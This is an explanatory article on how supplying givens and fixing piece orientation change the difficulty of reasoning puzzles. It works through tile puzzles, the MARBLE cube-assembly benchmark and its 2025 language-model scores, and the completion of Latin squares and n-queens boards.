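# Easier and Harder Versions of the Same Reasoning Task: Supplying Part of the Answer and Fixing Orientation

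## What makes one version of a puzzle easier than another?

Puzzles are a common way to test reasoning in people and computer programs. They have few rules, need little outside knowledge, and have answers that a computer can check quickly. Researchers who study language models, the programs behind chatbots, use logic grids, Sudoku, mazes and jigsaw-like assembly tasks. Puzzles are also easy to adjust, since their maker can place some of the pieces, forbid turning pieces, or shorten the task without changing the test for a correct answer. A difficulty ladder is a set of such versions ordered from easy to hard, with the change between versions stated.

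A single score on one version of a puzzle is weak evidence about why a model fails. A model that scores zero on an assembly puzzle may have misread the picture of the pieces, lost track of a piece after turning it, stopped before trying enough arrangements, or broken a rule about how to write the answer down. If the same model succeeds on a version that differs in only one respect, that difference probably explains the failure.

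*MARBLE* (Jiang, Ouerghemi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built on this reasoning, with three tasks for models that take in images as well as text. In one, the model assembles a cube from jigsaw-like faces. The easy tasks supply a symbolic state, a written description of the puzzle (such as an array of numbers), alongside the picture. They also have a short planning horizon, which is the length of the shortest sequence of moves that solves the task. The hard tasks have a long horizon and supply only the picture. A model that passes the easy set and fails the hard one could be failing because of the longer horizon or the missing description, so Jiang and colleagues also ran matched versions that change one and hold the other constant.

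Writing a puzzle as a constraint satisfaction problem helps show what a change removes. Such a problem has variables, a domain of possible values for each variable, and constraints on which values can occur together; Rossi, van Beek and Walsh (2006) give the standard definition in *Constraint Programming*. In Sudoku, the variables are the blank cells, the values are the digits 1 to 9, and the constraints forbid repeats in a row, column or box. Tile puzzles can be written the same way. *Proceedings of the 2026 XCSP3 Competition* (2026), from a contest between general-purpose constraint solvers, includes one in which square tiles with four coloured sides must fill a board so that touching sides match. The program for this puzzle lists every tile in each of its four rotations.

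A free choice is a decision the solver must make, such as which tile goes in a corner or which way up it lies. The search space is the set of all candidate answers that the rules of form allow, whether or not they are correct. In a tile puzzle, these rules require one tile in each position and no tile used twice, but a candidate is correct only if the sides also match.

### Four tiles on a board

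One example puzzle has a two-by-two board and four square tiles, P, Q, R and S. Each side of a tile has a number, and two touching sides fit if their numbers add up to zero. Weiss's *Nifty backtracking problem* uses the same rule in a programming exercise with nine tiles.

| Tile | Top | Right | Bottom | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | +3 | +1 | +2 | −4 |
| Q | −4 | +2 | +3 | −1 |
| R | −2 | +4 | −1 | −3 |
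| S | −3 | +1 | −2 | −4 |

The tiles appear here in the rotations that solve the puzzle, with P and Q in the top row and R and S below them, but the solver receives them unarranged. P's right side (+1) cancels Q's left side (−1), and the sides at the other three seams cancel in the same way.

There are 4! = 24 ways to assign four tiles to four positions. Each tile can also lie in any of four rotations, which gives 4⁴ = 256 combinations for every assignment and 24 × 256 = 6,144 candidates in total. Most of these come from orientation freedom, the ability to rotate or flip a piece. If the tiles could not turn, there would be only 24 candidates.

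Now suppose the puzzle-maker glues P into the top-left corner, the right way up. P is now a partial solution, which is a part of a correct answer that comes with the task. Items supplied this way are called givens. The other three tiles can fill the three remaining positions in any order, and each tile has four possible rotations, so 3! × 4³ = 384 candidates are left. If the puzzle-maker also marks the correct way up on Q, R and S, the solver only has to decide where each tile goes, and 3! = 6 candidates are left.

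In *Knowledge Transfer Between Simple Discrete Worlds*, Gangloff and Hůla (2026) define a completion problem as a grid with some cells given and the rest blank, where exactly one way of filling the blanks obeys the rules. Sudoku is a familiar example. They distinguish checking a full grid from recovering one, which is harder, and call the number of given cells only "a coarse proxy for difficulty".

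The table below lists four versions of the tile puzzle. The last column shows how many times a simple search program places a tile before it has found every answer, using a method described later.

| Version | Candidates | Correct answers | Odds of a random guess | Placements tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing supplied | 6,144 | 4 | 1 in 1,536 | 604 |
| P in the top-left corner, free to turn | 1,536 | 1 | 1 in 1,536 | 140 |
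| P in the corner, rotation fixed | 384 | 1 | 1 in 384 | 40 |
| P fixed, other rotations known | 6 | 1 | 1 in 6 | 6 |

The chance baseline is the score expected from guessing at random among the remaining candidates. With every rotation known, it is about 17%. A score of 20% is therefore weak evidence of skill on that version, but would be strong evidence on the version with nothing supplied. The baseline soon falls close to zero as tiles are added. In *A graph-theoretical approach to solving Scramble Squares puzzles*, Mason and Zhang (2012) put the odds of a random layout being correct as low as 4.2 in 100 billion for Scramble Squares, a commercial puzzle with nine tiles.

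### Turning a tile and turning the board

When nothing is supplied, the puzzle has four correct answers, but they are the same finished board rotated by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, so a solver who finds one has effectively found them all.

People use the word symmetry both for turning the whole board and for the freedom to turn a single tile, but the two have very different effects on difficulty. *On the Complexity of Breaking Symmetry* (2020) defines a symmetry as something that carries solutions onto solutions. Turning the whole board is a symmetry of the whole puzzle because each tile moves to the next corner and turns along with it, so the same sides still touch. It produces copies of a solution. Turning P alone by a quarter destroys the solution because P's +1 no longer faces Q's −1, so the rotation of a single tile is a choice that the solver can get wrong.

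Symmetry breaking means adding a condition that keeps one answer in each group of symmetric answers. *Symmetries of Symmetry Breaking Constraints* (2009) calls such a condition sound if it leaves at least one answer in every group and complete if it leaves exactly one. For the four tiles, requiring P to be in the top-left corner, at any rotation, is enough. Exactly one of the four rotations of a finished board puts P there, so the condition is both sound and complete. Mason and Zhang describe a search program for the nine-tile puzzle that similarly fixes the orientation of the first tile to avoid searching the same grid again in another rotation.

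This condition cuts the candidates from 6,144 to 1,536 and the correct answers from four to one, so a random guess is no more likely to be right. An exhaustive program saves work because it no longer finds every answer four times, but the condition reveals nothing about how the tiles fit together. Fixing P's rotation as well is a real hint, because it reveals which two of P's sides face the other tiles and makes a random guess four times as likely to be right. Together, the two restrictions cut the candidates by a factor of sixteen, to 384. Reporting only that total overstates the hint, because a factor of four comes from removing copies and only the other factor of four is information.

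### The size of the space and the work of solving

A program could solve the puzzle with P fixed by building and checking all 384 candidates, but this would be wasteful. The usual alternative is backtracking, in which the program places one tile at a time, checks immediately whether it fits its neighbours, and removes it if it does not. If nothing fits in a position, the program returns to the previous one and tries the next possibility there.

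With P fixed, the program starts at the top-right corner, where three tiles in four rotations give it twelve placements to try. P's right side carries +1, so only a tile with −1 on its left fits. Q fits in one rotation, R fits in one, and S never fits. Each of the other ten placements fails immediately, and the program drops all 2! × 4² = 32 candidates that begin with it. After twelve tries, the program has eliminated 320 of the 384 candidates without building any of them in full.

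It then follows the two survivors:

- With Q at the top right, the program has eight placements to try at the bottom left, and needs −2 on top. R and S each fit once. If R goes there, S completes the board in one of its four rotations, and that is the answer. If S goes there, R fails in all four.
- With R at the top right, the program again tries eight placements at the bottom left. Only S fits, and then Q fails in all four rotations.

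That makes 12 + 8 + 4 + 4 + 8 + 4 = 40 placements. The saving over listing candidates is modest here because the board is tiny, but it is far larger on bigger boards. Goodman, in *Impuzzable*, wrote a backtracking program for a nine-tile puzzle that the whole family had been unable to solve for months. The puzzle has 9! × 4⁹ = 95,126,814,720 possible arrangements. (Goodman's prose gives a lower total, but the article's formula and the program's output agree on this one.) The program made 56,592 checks, about one for every 1.7 million arrangements, and found four answers, which were again a single board in four rotations.

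A change to a puzzle need not affect the size of the search space and the work of solving by the same factor. Marking the rotations of Q, R and S shrinks the space by a factor of 64, from 384 candidates to 6, but the number of placements falls only from 40 to 6, a factor of less than seven. Without the hint, the requirement that sides match already ruled out most of the wrong rotations as soon as the program tried them, so much of what the hint removes took little work to reject.

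Constraints do not always prune so well, and for large puzzles there may be no method that is fast every time. A problem is NP-complete if a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, and if a fast method for solving it would also give one for every other problem whose answers are quick to check. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists.

Letting the solver rotate tiles can by itself make a type of puzzle NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. Ebbesen, Fischer and Witt (2017) proved this for matching tiles in a single row in *Edge-matching Problems with Rotations*. NP-hardness describes a type of puzzle across all sizes, so it does not apply to a single board with four tiles.

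No one has proved that NP-complete problems need exponential time, meaning that each extra variable multiplies the work by some fixed amount, though older texts often say they do. Behind that claim was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture that every method for 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about logical formulas, takes exponential time. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that refutes the conjecture. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the algorithm does not extend to all problems with quickly checkable answers. It does not make actual puzzles easier either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that on any input small enough to fit in a computer's memory, the algorithm still amounts to an exhaustive search.

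For a particular puzzle, solver effort is the more useful measure. It is the work an exact program does on that instance, counted in search nodes (the partial answers it visits), conflicts or backtracks. *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) recorded both size and effort for 1,000 logic grid puzzles, which involve working out from clues who lives in which house, drinks what and so on. With N houses and M attributes, the search space has (N!)^M candidates. Three houses with four attributes give 1,296, and four houses with three attributes give 13,824, although both grids have twelve cells to fill.

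Lin and colleagues then ran Z3, a widely used solver, 32 times on each puzzle and averaged the number of conflicts, the points at which a contradiction forces the program to backtrack. A puzzle with no conflicts can usually be solved by deduction from one clue to the next, however many candidates it has, while one with many conflicts requires the solver to make assumptions and abandon them.

Solver effort depends on the program as well as the puzzle, a weakness that a count of candidates does not have. Mason and Zhang suggest starting a nine-tile search with the tile most likely to find partners on all four sides, but they concede that on some puzzles this order is no faster than a random one. Which of two puzzles is harder can therefore depend on which of two solvers is used, and a language model may not work like either solver.

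## How were the easy and hard cube puzzles built?

The 2026 version of MARBLE has three tasks and matched comparisons. The original, which Jiang and colleagues posted in June 2025, had two tasks: M-PORTAL, based on levels of the video game Portal 2, and M-CUBE, in which a model assembles a cube from six flat pieces. M-CUBE has a hard version, CUBE, and an easy one, CUBE-easy. In 2025 no model solved any CUBE puzzles, while the best model solved 72% of the CUBE-easy puzzles it attempted. CUBE and CUBE-easy differ in three ways at once, so working out how much help CUBE-easy gives takes some arithmetic.

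### From a foam toy to a data set

M-CUBE copies the Happy Cube, a toy created by the Belgian inventor Dirk Laureyssens in 1986. The toy has six foam pieces, each a 5 × 5 square with notched edges, that lock together into a hollow cube. András, Sipos and Soós (*Which is harder?*, 2013) used it to teach mathematical modelling to teenagers and expressed its rules mathematically. They represent each piece as a 5 × 5 array, with a 1 for each filled square and a 0 for each gap. The central 3 × 3 block is always full, so pieces differ only in the 16 border squares.

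Two edges fit if exactly one of the two pieces is full at each square between the corners. If the squares of the touching edges are a₁ to a₅ and b₁ to b₅, then aᵢ + bᵢ = 1 for i = 2, 3 and 4. An edge whose middle squares are 1, 0, 1 therefore fits only an edge with 0, 1, 0. Three pieces meet at each corner of the cube, and exactly one of them must fill it. Two neighbours may both leave a corner empty if the third piece can fill it, so mistakes can stay hidden for some time. András and colleagues observe that there are usually many ways to join the first few pieces, sometimes even the first five, before the last one turns out not to fit.

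Jiang and colleagues generate their puzzles with a program that starts from a finished 5 × 5 × 5 cube. The program leaves the middle of each face unchanged and randomly assigns every other surface cell to one of the faces that meet there. Each of the 36 cells along the edges can go to either of two faces, and each of the 8 corner cells to any of three. This gives 2³⁶ × 3⁸, or about 450 trillion, ways to divide the surface, so the program is unlikely to run out of new puzzles.

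Cutting up a finished cube also guarantees that every puzzle has a solution. *The Search for a Cube Puzzle*, by van Kreveld, uses the same method to design a related puzzle with eight pieces, each made of one corner of a cube and three half-edges. Van Kreveld wanted a set of pieces with a single solution, and there were 125,970 possible sets. The program cut a solved cube in all 4¹² = 16,777,216 possible ways and grouped the results by the pieces they produced, instead of trying to solve each set. Only 34 sets met all the requirements.

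For CUBE, the program shuffles the six pieces and draws them in three dimensions from a random viewpoint. The camera moves up to 20 degrees up or down and up to 30 degrees sideways from a standard position. Jiang and colleagues chose these limits by looking at the results, to keep the shapes easy to make out. Each piece therefore appears at a slant rather than as a flat diagram.

For each piece, the model must give a face of the cube and an orientation. It gives the orientation by naming which two of the piece's four numbered edges are on the left and on top when the solver looks straight at that face. Any of the four edges can be on the left, and either of its neighbours can then be on top, so there are eight orientations, four rotations with the piece right side up and four with it flipped. The sample solution in the paper puts piece A on the back of the cube with edge 2 on the left and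 edge 1 on top. If the numbers run clockwise, A must be flipped, because edge 3 would otherwise be on top. By the same test, four of the six pieces in that solution are flipped.

Jiang and colleagues wrote a validator, a program that places the pieces as the model's answer specifies and accepts any assembly that closes without gaps or overlaps. Checking against a stored solution would not work, because a finished cube can rest on any of its six faces and point in any of four directions, so the same cube has 24 different written answers. The data set they released includes a reference solution for each puzzle, which they describe as only "one of the valid solutions". The validator can also report which edges clash, but the score gives no credit for a cube that is nearly right.

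### The three changes in CUBE-easy

Each version has 1,000 puzzles. In CUBE-easy, the model receives the six pieces as arrays of ones and zeros instead of a picture. Each puzzle can also be solved without flipping any piece, and the prompt gives the position and orientation of four of the six pieces. These last two changes shrink the search space, while the arrays only remove the need to read an image.

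We count candidates the same way as for the four tiles. With m pieces missing, there are m! × 8ᵐ candidates if pieces can be flipped and m! × 4ᵐ if they can't. This gives 6! × 8⁶ = 188,743,680 for CUBE and 2! × 4² = 32 for CUBE-easy. Jiang and colleagues report the same totals.

| Missing pieces | Candidates with flips | Candidates without flips | Ratio | Correct answers (with flips / without) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
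| 1 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 / 1 |
| 2 | 128 | 32 | 4 | 1 / 1 |
| 3 | 3,072 | 384 | 8 | 1 / 1 |
| 4 | 98,304 | 6,144 | 16 | 1 / 1 |
| 5 | 3,932,160 | 122,880 | 32 | 1 / 1 |
| 6 | 188,743,680 | 2,949,120 | 64 | 48 / 24 |

The last column assumes that the pieces form only one cube, counting rotations and mirror images of the whole cube as the same solution. András and colleagues found this was true of 11 of the 12 commercial cubes they analysed; the other had three different solutions. A piece that looks the same after a turn or a flip would nominally add a few more correct answers.

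Ruling out flips halves the number of orientations for each missing piece, so it divides the number of possible arrangements by 2⁶ = 64 in the full puzzle but by only 2² = 4 when two pieces are missing. How much of CUBE-easy's reduction comes from flips therefore depends on which change is counted first. Counting flips first attributes a factor of 64 to them and 92,160 to the four given pieces, while counting the given pieces first attributes 1,474,560 to them and only 4 to flips. The total reduction is a factor of 5,898,240 in either order, which Jiang and colleagues round down to five million.

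The count of 32 also depends on the model leaving every piece right side up. If it includes flipped pieces, it has 128 candidates to choose from, and its chance of guessing correctly falls from 3.1% to 0.8%.

### Why the first given is free

The four givens do not help equally, and being given piece A's placement does not help at all. A solver starting from nothing can put A on any of six faces, in any of four rotations, which makes 24 placements. The finished cube also has 24 positions, and each puts A in a different one of those placements. Any placement the solver picks for A is therefore correct in exactly one position of the finished cube.

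The table shows that fixing one piece doesn't change the odds of a random guess being right. Without flips, it cuts the candidates from 2,949,120 to 122,880 and the correct answers from 24 to one, both by a factor of 24, so the chance is 1 in 122,880 either way. With flips, the factor is 48, because every solution then has a mirror image, which the solver can build by flipping all six pieces and rearranging them to match. The candidates fall from 188,743,680 to 3,932,160 and the correct answers from 48 to one, so the chance is 1 in 3,932,160 either way.

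Fixing tile P's rotation on the two-by-two board was a hint, but the cube has more symmetry. Turning the whole cube about the middle of a face rotates the piece there without moving it to another face. Fixing the first piece's rotation as well as its position therefore gives no hint.

Puzzle-makers often leave the first piece out of their counts for this reason. Van Kreveld counts 7! × 3⁷ = 11,022,480 ways to try fitting eight pieces together. Including the first piece would give 24 times as many. András and colleagues also note that assembly can start from any piece, since each has a place in the solution. With the first piece left out, CUBE has 3,932,160 candidates.

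A factor of 48 in the 5,898,240-fold reduction from CUBE to CUBE-easy comes from symmetric copies. The remaining factor of 122,880 is the real improvement in the odds of a random guess, from 1 in 3,932,160 to 1 in 32. Ruling out flips contributes a factor of 32 to this improvement (the other factor of 2 in its total of 64 comes from dropping the mirror images), and the second, third and fourth givens together contribute a factor of 3,840.

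### How much work the changes save

A backtracking program gains far less than these factors suggest. On a CUBE-easy puzzle, it can try two pieces in four rotations each on the first open face, which makes eight placements. At least three of the surrounding pieces are already in place, so nine squares along the edges have to match, and a wrong placement fits by chance only about once in 512 tries. The program then tries the last piece in its four rotations, so it has usually finished after 12 placements.

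For the full puzzle, an exact program can put the first piece anywhere and try the other five, in eight orientations each, on a neighbouring face. Only three squares have to match there, so about one in eight of the wrong placements fits, or roughly five. Later faces touch two, three and finally four placed pieces, which rules out most of the remaining arrangements. If unrelated edges match only by chance, the whole search takes about 370 placements on average, and fewer if the program also checks the corners. By this estimate, CUBE takes the program about 30 times as much work as CUBE-easy, although it has almost six million times as many candidates.

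Cubes with the same number of candidates can also take different amounts of work to solve. All twelve of the toys that András and colleagues studied have 188,743,680 candidates, but the times 120 students took to assemble them varied widely, and the manufacturer's difficulty ratings did not predict which would take longest. One cube, named Watt, has a piece with an edge that only one other piece can fit. A solver who starts there needs at most three attempts. Most of the students did not notice this, and on average they took considerably longer over Watt than over some cubes without such an easy starting point.

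### Scores in 2025

Jiang and colleagues tested twelve models, including the leading ones of mid-2025. Nine accepted images. The other three, Qwen3-235B and two releases of DeepSeek-R1, accepted only text, so they received arrays in both versions. The table below lists each model's published scores, its average output length, and the limit the researchers set on that length. Lengths are in tokens, the word fragments that language models produce.

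| Model | CUBE (%) | CUBE-easy (%) | Tokens on CUBE | Tokens on CUBE-easy | Token limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.0 | 72.0 | 1,900 | 21,000 | 40,000 |
| o4-mini | 0.0 | 16.0 | 1,600 | 11,000 | 25,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0 | 14.0 | 16,300 | 17,300 | 16,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0 | 11.0 | 27,800 | 28,400 | 25,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 21,300 | 21,300 | 16,000 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.0 | 7.4 | 13,200 | 13,200 | 16,000 |
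| InternVL3-78B | 0.0 | 2.8 | 100 | 1,000 | 16,000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 2.0 | 200 | 600 | 16,000 |
| Seed1.5-VL | 0.0 | 2.0 | 3,900 | 16,600 | 16,000 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.0 | 2.0 | 300 | 800 | 16,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.0 | 1.6 | 700 | 1,200 | 16,000 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0 | 0.3 | 7,200 | 16,100 | 16,000 |
| Random guess | 0.00001 | 3.1 | – | – | – |

The chance baseline for CUBE seems to count only the 24 rotated copies of the solution. Including the mirror images would double the baseline, but it would still be negligible.

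OpenAI's o3 is far ahead on CUBE-easy, but the other scores are harder to interpret. To save money, Jiang and colleagues ran the closed models on 200 M-CUBE puzzles rather than all 2,000, probably about 100 per version, judging by the standard deviations they report. Claude scored 7.4%, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, so its score is less than two standard deviations above chance, as is DeepSeek-R1-0528's. Six models scored above the baseline, but only four by a convincing margin. Zero out of 100 on CUBE is also weaker evidence than zero out of 1,000, since a model that could solve 2% of the puzzles would score zero on 100 of them about one time in eight.

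Llama 4 Scout, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3 did worse than random guessing on CUBE-easy, by too much for chance to explain. Their answers must often have fallen outside the 32 candidates. The models may have flipped pieces unnecessarily, moved one of the given pieces, or failed to give a complete answer.

For Qwen3, the last explanation seems likely. Its output averaged 16,100 tokens, which is about the limit, so most of its attempts probably ended before it reached an answer. Seed1.5-VL, Gemini and both DeepSeek models also averaged more than their listed limits. The limit for o3 was 40,000 tokens, the highest of all, and it used about half of that on average. Part of its lead may therefore come from its higher limit, though o4-mini stayed well under its own limit and scored only 16%.

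Token counts also cast doubt on the idea that o3 tried to search the full puzzle but made mistakes along the way. It produced an average of 21,000 tokens per CUBE-easy puzzle but only 1,900 per CUBE puzzle, even though CUBE requires far more work. Jiang and colleagues suspect that these models reason less when the input is a picture. Gemini, however, produced almost 28,000 tokens per CUBE puzzle and also solved none.

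The jump from 0% to 72% does not show which of the three changes helped o3. The text-only models received arrays on CUBE too and still scored zero, so replacing the picture with arrays was not enough for them. There is no equivalent score for o3, which might have solved some full puzzles from arrays.

### Testing the causes one at a time

Jiang and colleagues tested whether eight models could read the pictures by giving them 200 images of single pieces and asking for each piece as a 5 × 5 array. The models got around 70% of the squares right. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 76%, but no model got a whole piece right.

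An accuracy of 70% is close to what a model could get by guessing without looking at the picture. The prompt tells the model that the nine central squares are always full. If it fills those in and guesses at random on each of the 16 border squares, it will get 9 + 8 = 17 of the 25 squares right on average, or 68%. Marking every corner as a gap raises this to about 71%, because only one of the three pieces that meet at a corner fills it. Gemini's 76% is 19 squares out of 25. If it got all nine central squares right, it read only ten of the 16 border squares correctly.

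Assembling the cube requires much more accurate reading than this. The six pieces together have 96 border squares. To read all 96 correctly even half the time, a model would need about 99.3% accuracy per square, assuming its errors are independent. Given how well these models could read in 2025, they were almost certain to score zero on CUBE, however well they could search.

Jiang and colleagues then tested DeepSeek-R1 on puzzles given as arrays instead of pictures, varying only the number of missing pieces and whether flips were needed. With one piece missing and no flips, the model solved 57% of the puzzles, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four candidates. In the main test, with two pieces missing, it solved 14%, against a baseline of 3.1%. With more than three missing, it solved none. Since the model saw no pictures, misreading them cannot explain the decline.

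DeepSeek-R1 failed 43% of even the easiest of these puzzles, in which a single piece is missing. All four of the piece's neighbours are in place, so the solver only has to compare each rotation with the edges around the hole. The errors must have come from comparing the edges, working out which edge of one face meets which edge of another, or writing the orientation in the required form. There are only four candidates, or eight for a model that also considers flips, so a large search space cannot be the reason.

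In a final experiment, Jiang and colleagues let o4-mini use the validator. The model proposed a solution, received feedback and tried again, for up to five rounds. One form of feedback said only whether the answer was correct. The other also listed the edges that clashed, such as the one between the top and back faces. On CUBE-easy, accuracy rose from about 10% in the first round to as much as 28% in the fifth, and the detailed feedback always worked better. (In the main test, the same model had scored 16% in a single attempt, so differences of a few points between runs mean little.)

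Some of that gain comes from having more attempts. With 32 candidates, a guesser who never repeats a rejected answer has a 5 in 32 chance (about 16%) of finding the solution within five rounds. A model that solves 10% of the puzzles in the first round and then guesses among the untried candidates would reach about 22% by the fifth. With the detailed feedback, o4-mini did only slightly better than that, even though a list of clashing edges often shows which piece is wrong.

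Neither form of feedback raised the score on CUBE above zero. With millions of candidate arrangements, four extra guesses make no difference, so the model would have had to use the list of clashes to correct its arrangement from one round to the next. Jiang and colleagues point out that many reasoning models discard their earlier reasoning between rounds. Such a model still has its last answer and the validator's reply, but it has to work out again why it placed each piece where it did.

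## Does fixing part of a solution always make a problem easier?

Supplying pieces never made the search longer on the two-by-two board or in the cube puzzle. In other problems, fixing a few values in advance can turn a puzzle that needs no search into a very hard one, or leave it with no solution. Researchers in constraint solving have studied this effect since the 1990s, mostly on partly filled grids.

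### Completing a Latin square

A Latin square of order n is an n × n grid filled with n symbols so that each symbol appears once in every row and once in every column. A finished Sudoku is a Latin square of order 9 in which each 3 × 3 box also contains every symbol once. Making a Latin square from scratch takes no search. The top row can list the symbols in any order, and each later row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last symbol moved to the front.

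This recipe may fail if some cells already contain symbols. Suppose a four-by-four grid has A, B and C in the first three cells of the top row, and D in the last cell of the second row. No symbol repeats in any row or column, but the grid can't be completed, because the last cell of the top row needs a D and its column already has one. A grid of this size needs at least four givens for this to happen. Evans conjectured in 1960 that every n × n grid with at most n − 1 filled cells and no repeats can be completed, and Smetaniuk proved it in 1981.

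The quasigroup completion problem, which asks whether a partly filled Latin square can be completed, is NP-complete. Gomes and Selman (1997), in *Problem Structure in the Presence of Perturbations*, proposed it as a test for search programs. Gomes (1997), in *Exploiting Stochasticity in Systematic Search*, describes their experiments on grids of order 11 to 15, with 1,000 random grids for each setting. They counted how often a program backtracked before it completed a grid or proved that no completion existed. The median count was low when few cells were filled in advance, peaked when about 42% were filled, and then fell steeply.

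At about the same point, the grids switch from almost all having a completion to almost none. With few givens, there are many completions, so most guesses can lead to one. With many givens, a contradiction soon appears. In between, completions are scarce and a wrong guess may go unnoticed for a long time. *Randomness and Structure*, a handbook chapter, describes such problems as being on a "knife-edge". Random 3-SAT formulas have a similar peak in difficulty.

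Most grids well past the peak of this curve are easy only in the sense that a program can quickly prove they have no answer, so a puzzle-maker would not call them easy.

How easy an empty or nearly empty grid is to complete depends on the program. Gomes tested a program whose rule for choosing cells reproduces the row-shifting recipe, and it never backtracked on empty grids. A program with a more general rule, which fills the cell with the fewest remaining options, hit the limit of 100,000 backtracks on an empty grid of order 32. When Gomes pre-assigned 5% of the cells, the specialised program slowed down so much that the general one overtook it. The general program did better with 1% of the cells filled than with none.

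### Filled cells and holes

The 42% in these experiments is the share of cells filled, so the hardest grids were about 58% empty. Many later papers count the empty cells, or holes, instead. A grid with 42% holes is 58% full, so confusing the two conventions gives the wrong fill level for the hardest grids.

How a grid is made also affects whether it can be completed. Achlioptas, Gomes and colleagues (2000), in *Generating Satisfiable Problem Instances*, start from a random finished Latin square and erase some of the cells. The result, which they call a quasigroup with holes, always has a completion, just as a cube puzzle cut from a finished cube always has a solution. This guarantee is useful for testing programs that can find an answer but cannot prove that none exists, because when such a program fails on an arbitrary grid, the grid may have no completion.

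Knowing that an answer exists does not make it easy to find. Suppose a method could complete every quasigroup with holes within a known, short time. We could run it on any partly filled grid and stop it at the time limit. If it had not found a completion, none would exist. This would be a fast method for the quasigroup completion problem, which is NP-complete, so completing a quasigroup with holes is NP-hard.

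The curve for these grids also goes from easy to hard and back to easy, but peaks at a different point. Kautz, Ruan and colleagues, in *Balance and Filtering in Structured Satisfiable Problems*, put the peak at about one-third holes for order 28. Grid size explains some of the difference from 58% holes. Achlioptas and colleagues found that the number of holes at the peak grows roughly as n^1.55, while the number of cells grows as n², so the hardest share of holes falls as grids get larger. Extending this rule down to order 14 would put the peak at about 45% holes, still well below 58%.

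All the givens in these grids are correct because they come from a finished square. But the grids that Achlioptas and colleagues tested became much harder as the share of givens rose from 55% to about two-thirds, then became easier again as it rose further.

### Where the holes are

Two grids with the same number of holes can differ greatly in difficulty. If a row has a single hole, only one symbol can go there. If a row is empty and the rest of the grid is filled correctly, the row can always be completed. When the holes take up whole columns, a program can quickly fill one column at a time without having to undo earlier choices. Kautz and colleagues therefore expected the hardest grids to have the same number of holes in every row and column, which leaves no obvious place to start.

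The tests used grids of order 33. The table gives the median effort at the hardest setting for each kind of grid. Satz and Sato are exact programs, while Walksat starts with a complete set of guesses and changes them one at a time.

| How the grids were made | Satz (backtracks) | Sato (branches) | Walksat (changes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holes punched at random | 41 | 300,000 | 4 million |
| Cells pre-assigned at random, unsolvable grids removed | 394 | 1.5 million | 100 million |
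| Holes punched evenly | 4,984 | 8 million | 600 million |

Spreading the holes evenly multiplied the effort by about 120 for Satz, 27 for Sato and 150 for Walksat. Because the three programs work differently, the extra difficulty probably comes from the grids rather than from a weakness in one program.

Equal numbers of holes in each row and column are not enough alone to make a puzzle hard. Holes are hardest to fill when each depends on many others across the grid. If two rows have holes only in the same two columns, and those columns have no other holes, the four cells form a separate small puzzle. Kautz and colleagues also made grids with all the holes in a band along the diagonal, then shuffled the rows and columns 1,000 times to hide the band. The solver Satz completed every one with at most one backtrack.

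Horvitz, Ruan and colleagues (2001), in *A Bayesian Approach to Tackling Hard Computational Problems*, found that the balance of holes also matters during a search. They ran a partly random search program 5,000 times on one grid of order 34 with 380 holes. Their statistical model used the first 1,000 choices in a run to predict whether the run would be shorter or longer than the median, and it was right 96% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that ignored those choices. The model's first test was how the spread of the remaining holes changed, and runs in which the holes stayed evenly spread tended to be long.

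Achlioptas and colleagues connect the peak in difficulty to the backbone, the set of variables that take the same value in every solution. As the number of holes in a grid increases, the share of empty cells that belong to the backbone falls abruptly from almost all to almost none. This drop happens close to where the grids are hardest.

They suggest, only as an intuition, that a backtracking program loses the most time when it makes a wrong choice early. If the backbone is tiny, few early choices are wrong, because most values appear in some solution. If nearly every cell is in the backbone, wrong choices are common but soon lead to a contradiction. With a partial backbone, the program can easily make a wrong choice and then search for a long time before reaching a contradiction.

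### Queens on a chessboard

The n-queens puzzle asks for n queens on an n × n chessboard with no two in the same row, column or diagonal. It has a solution for every n above 3, and Kunt (2023), in *The n-Queens Problem in Higher Dimensions*, notes that one can be built in time proportional to n. On a seven-by-seven board, for example, the queens can go in columns 2, 4, 6, 1, 3, 5 and 7, from the top row down.

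Now suppose the board starts with two queens, one in row 1, column 1 and the other in row 2, column 7. They do not attack each other, and each can be part of a solution, but no solution contains both. Some queen must occupy column 2, and it can only go in rows 3 to 6, because rows 1 and 2 are taken and the queen in row 2 attacks the square in row 7. If it goes in row 3, the queens in rows 4 and 5 must go in columns 6 and 3, which leaves every square in row 6 under attack. The other three positions fail in a similar way.

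The recipes are of little help here. Glock, Munhá Correia and Sudakov (2021) point out in *The n-queens completion problem* that the recipes produce very rigid patterns, which a few given queens can rule out. The solver then has to search for a different kind of solution.

Gent, Jefferson and Nightingale (2017), in *Complexity of n-Queens Completion*, proved that deciding whether a set of given queens can be completed is NP-complete. For an empty board, the answer depends only on n and is yes whenever n is above 3. Given queens can carry much more information, and Gent and colleagues showed how to translate a type of logical formula into a board with queens already on it. Each variable becomes a small group of free squares that can be filled in two ways, one for true and one for false. Shared diagonals block the combinations that would make the formula false.

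The translation gives exactly one completed board for each way of making the formula true, so it also proves that counting the completions is hard. Franz Nauck posed an early example of the completion problem in 1850, with queens on b4 and d5 of an ordinary chessboard. Only two of the 92 solutions for the empty board contain both queens. These two solutions share a queen on e8 but differ in the other five rows, so e8 is the only square in the backbone apart from the givens.

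Glock and colleagues proved that, on a large enough n × n board, any placement of up to n/60 queens that do not attack each other can be extended to a full solution, but some placements of about n/4 queens cannot. Nielsen (2026), in *Improved asymptotic upper bound on the n-queens completion threshold*, lowered the n/4 figure to 0.216n.

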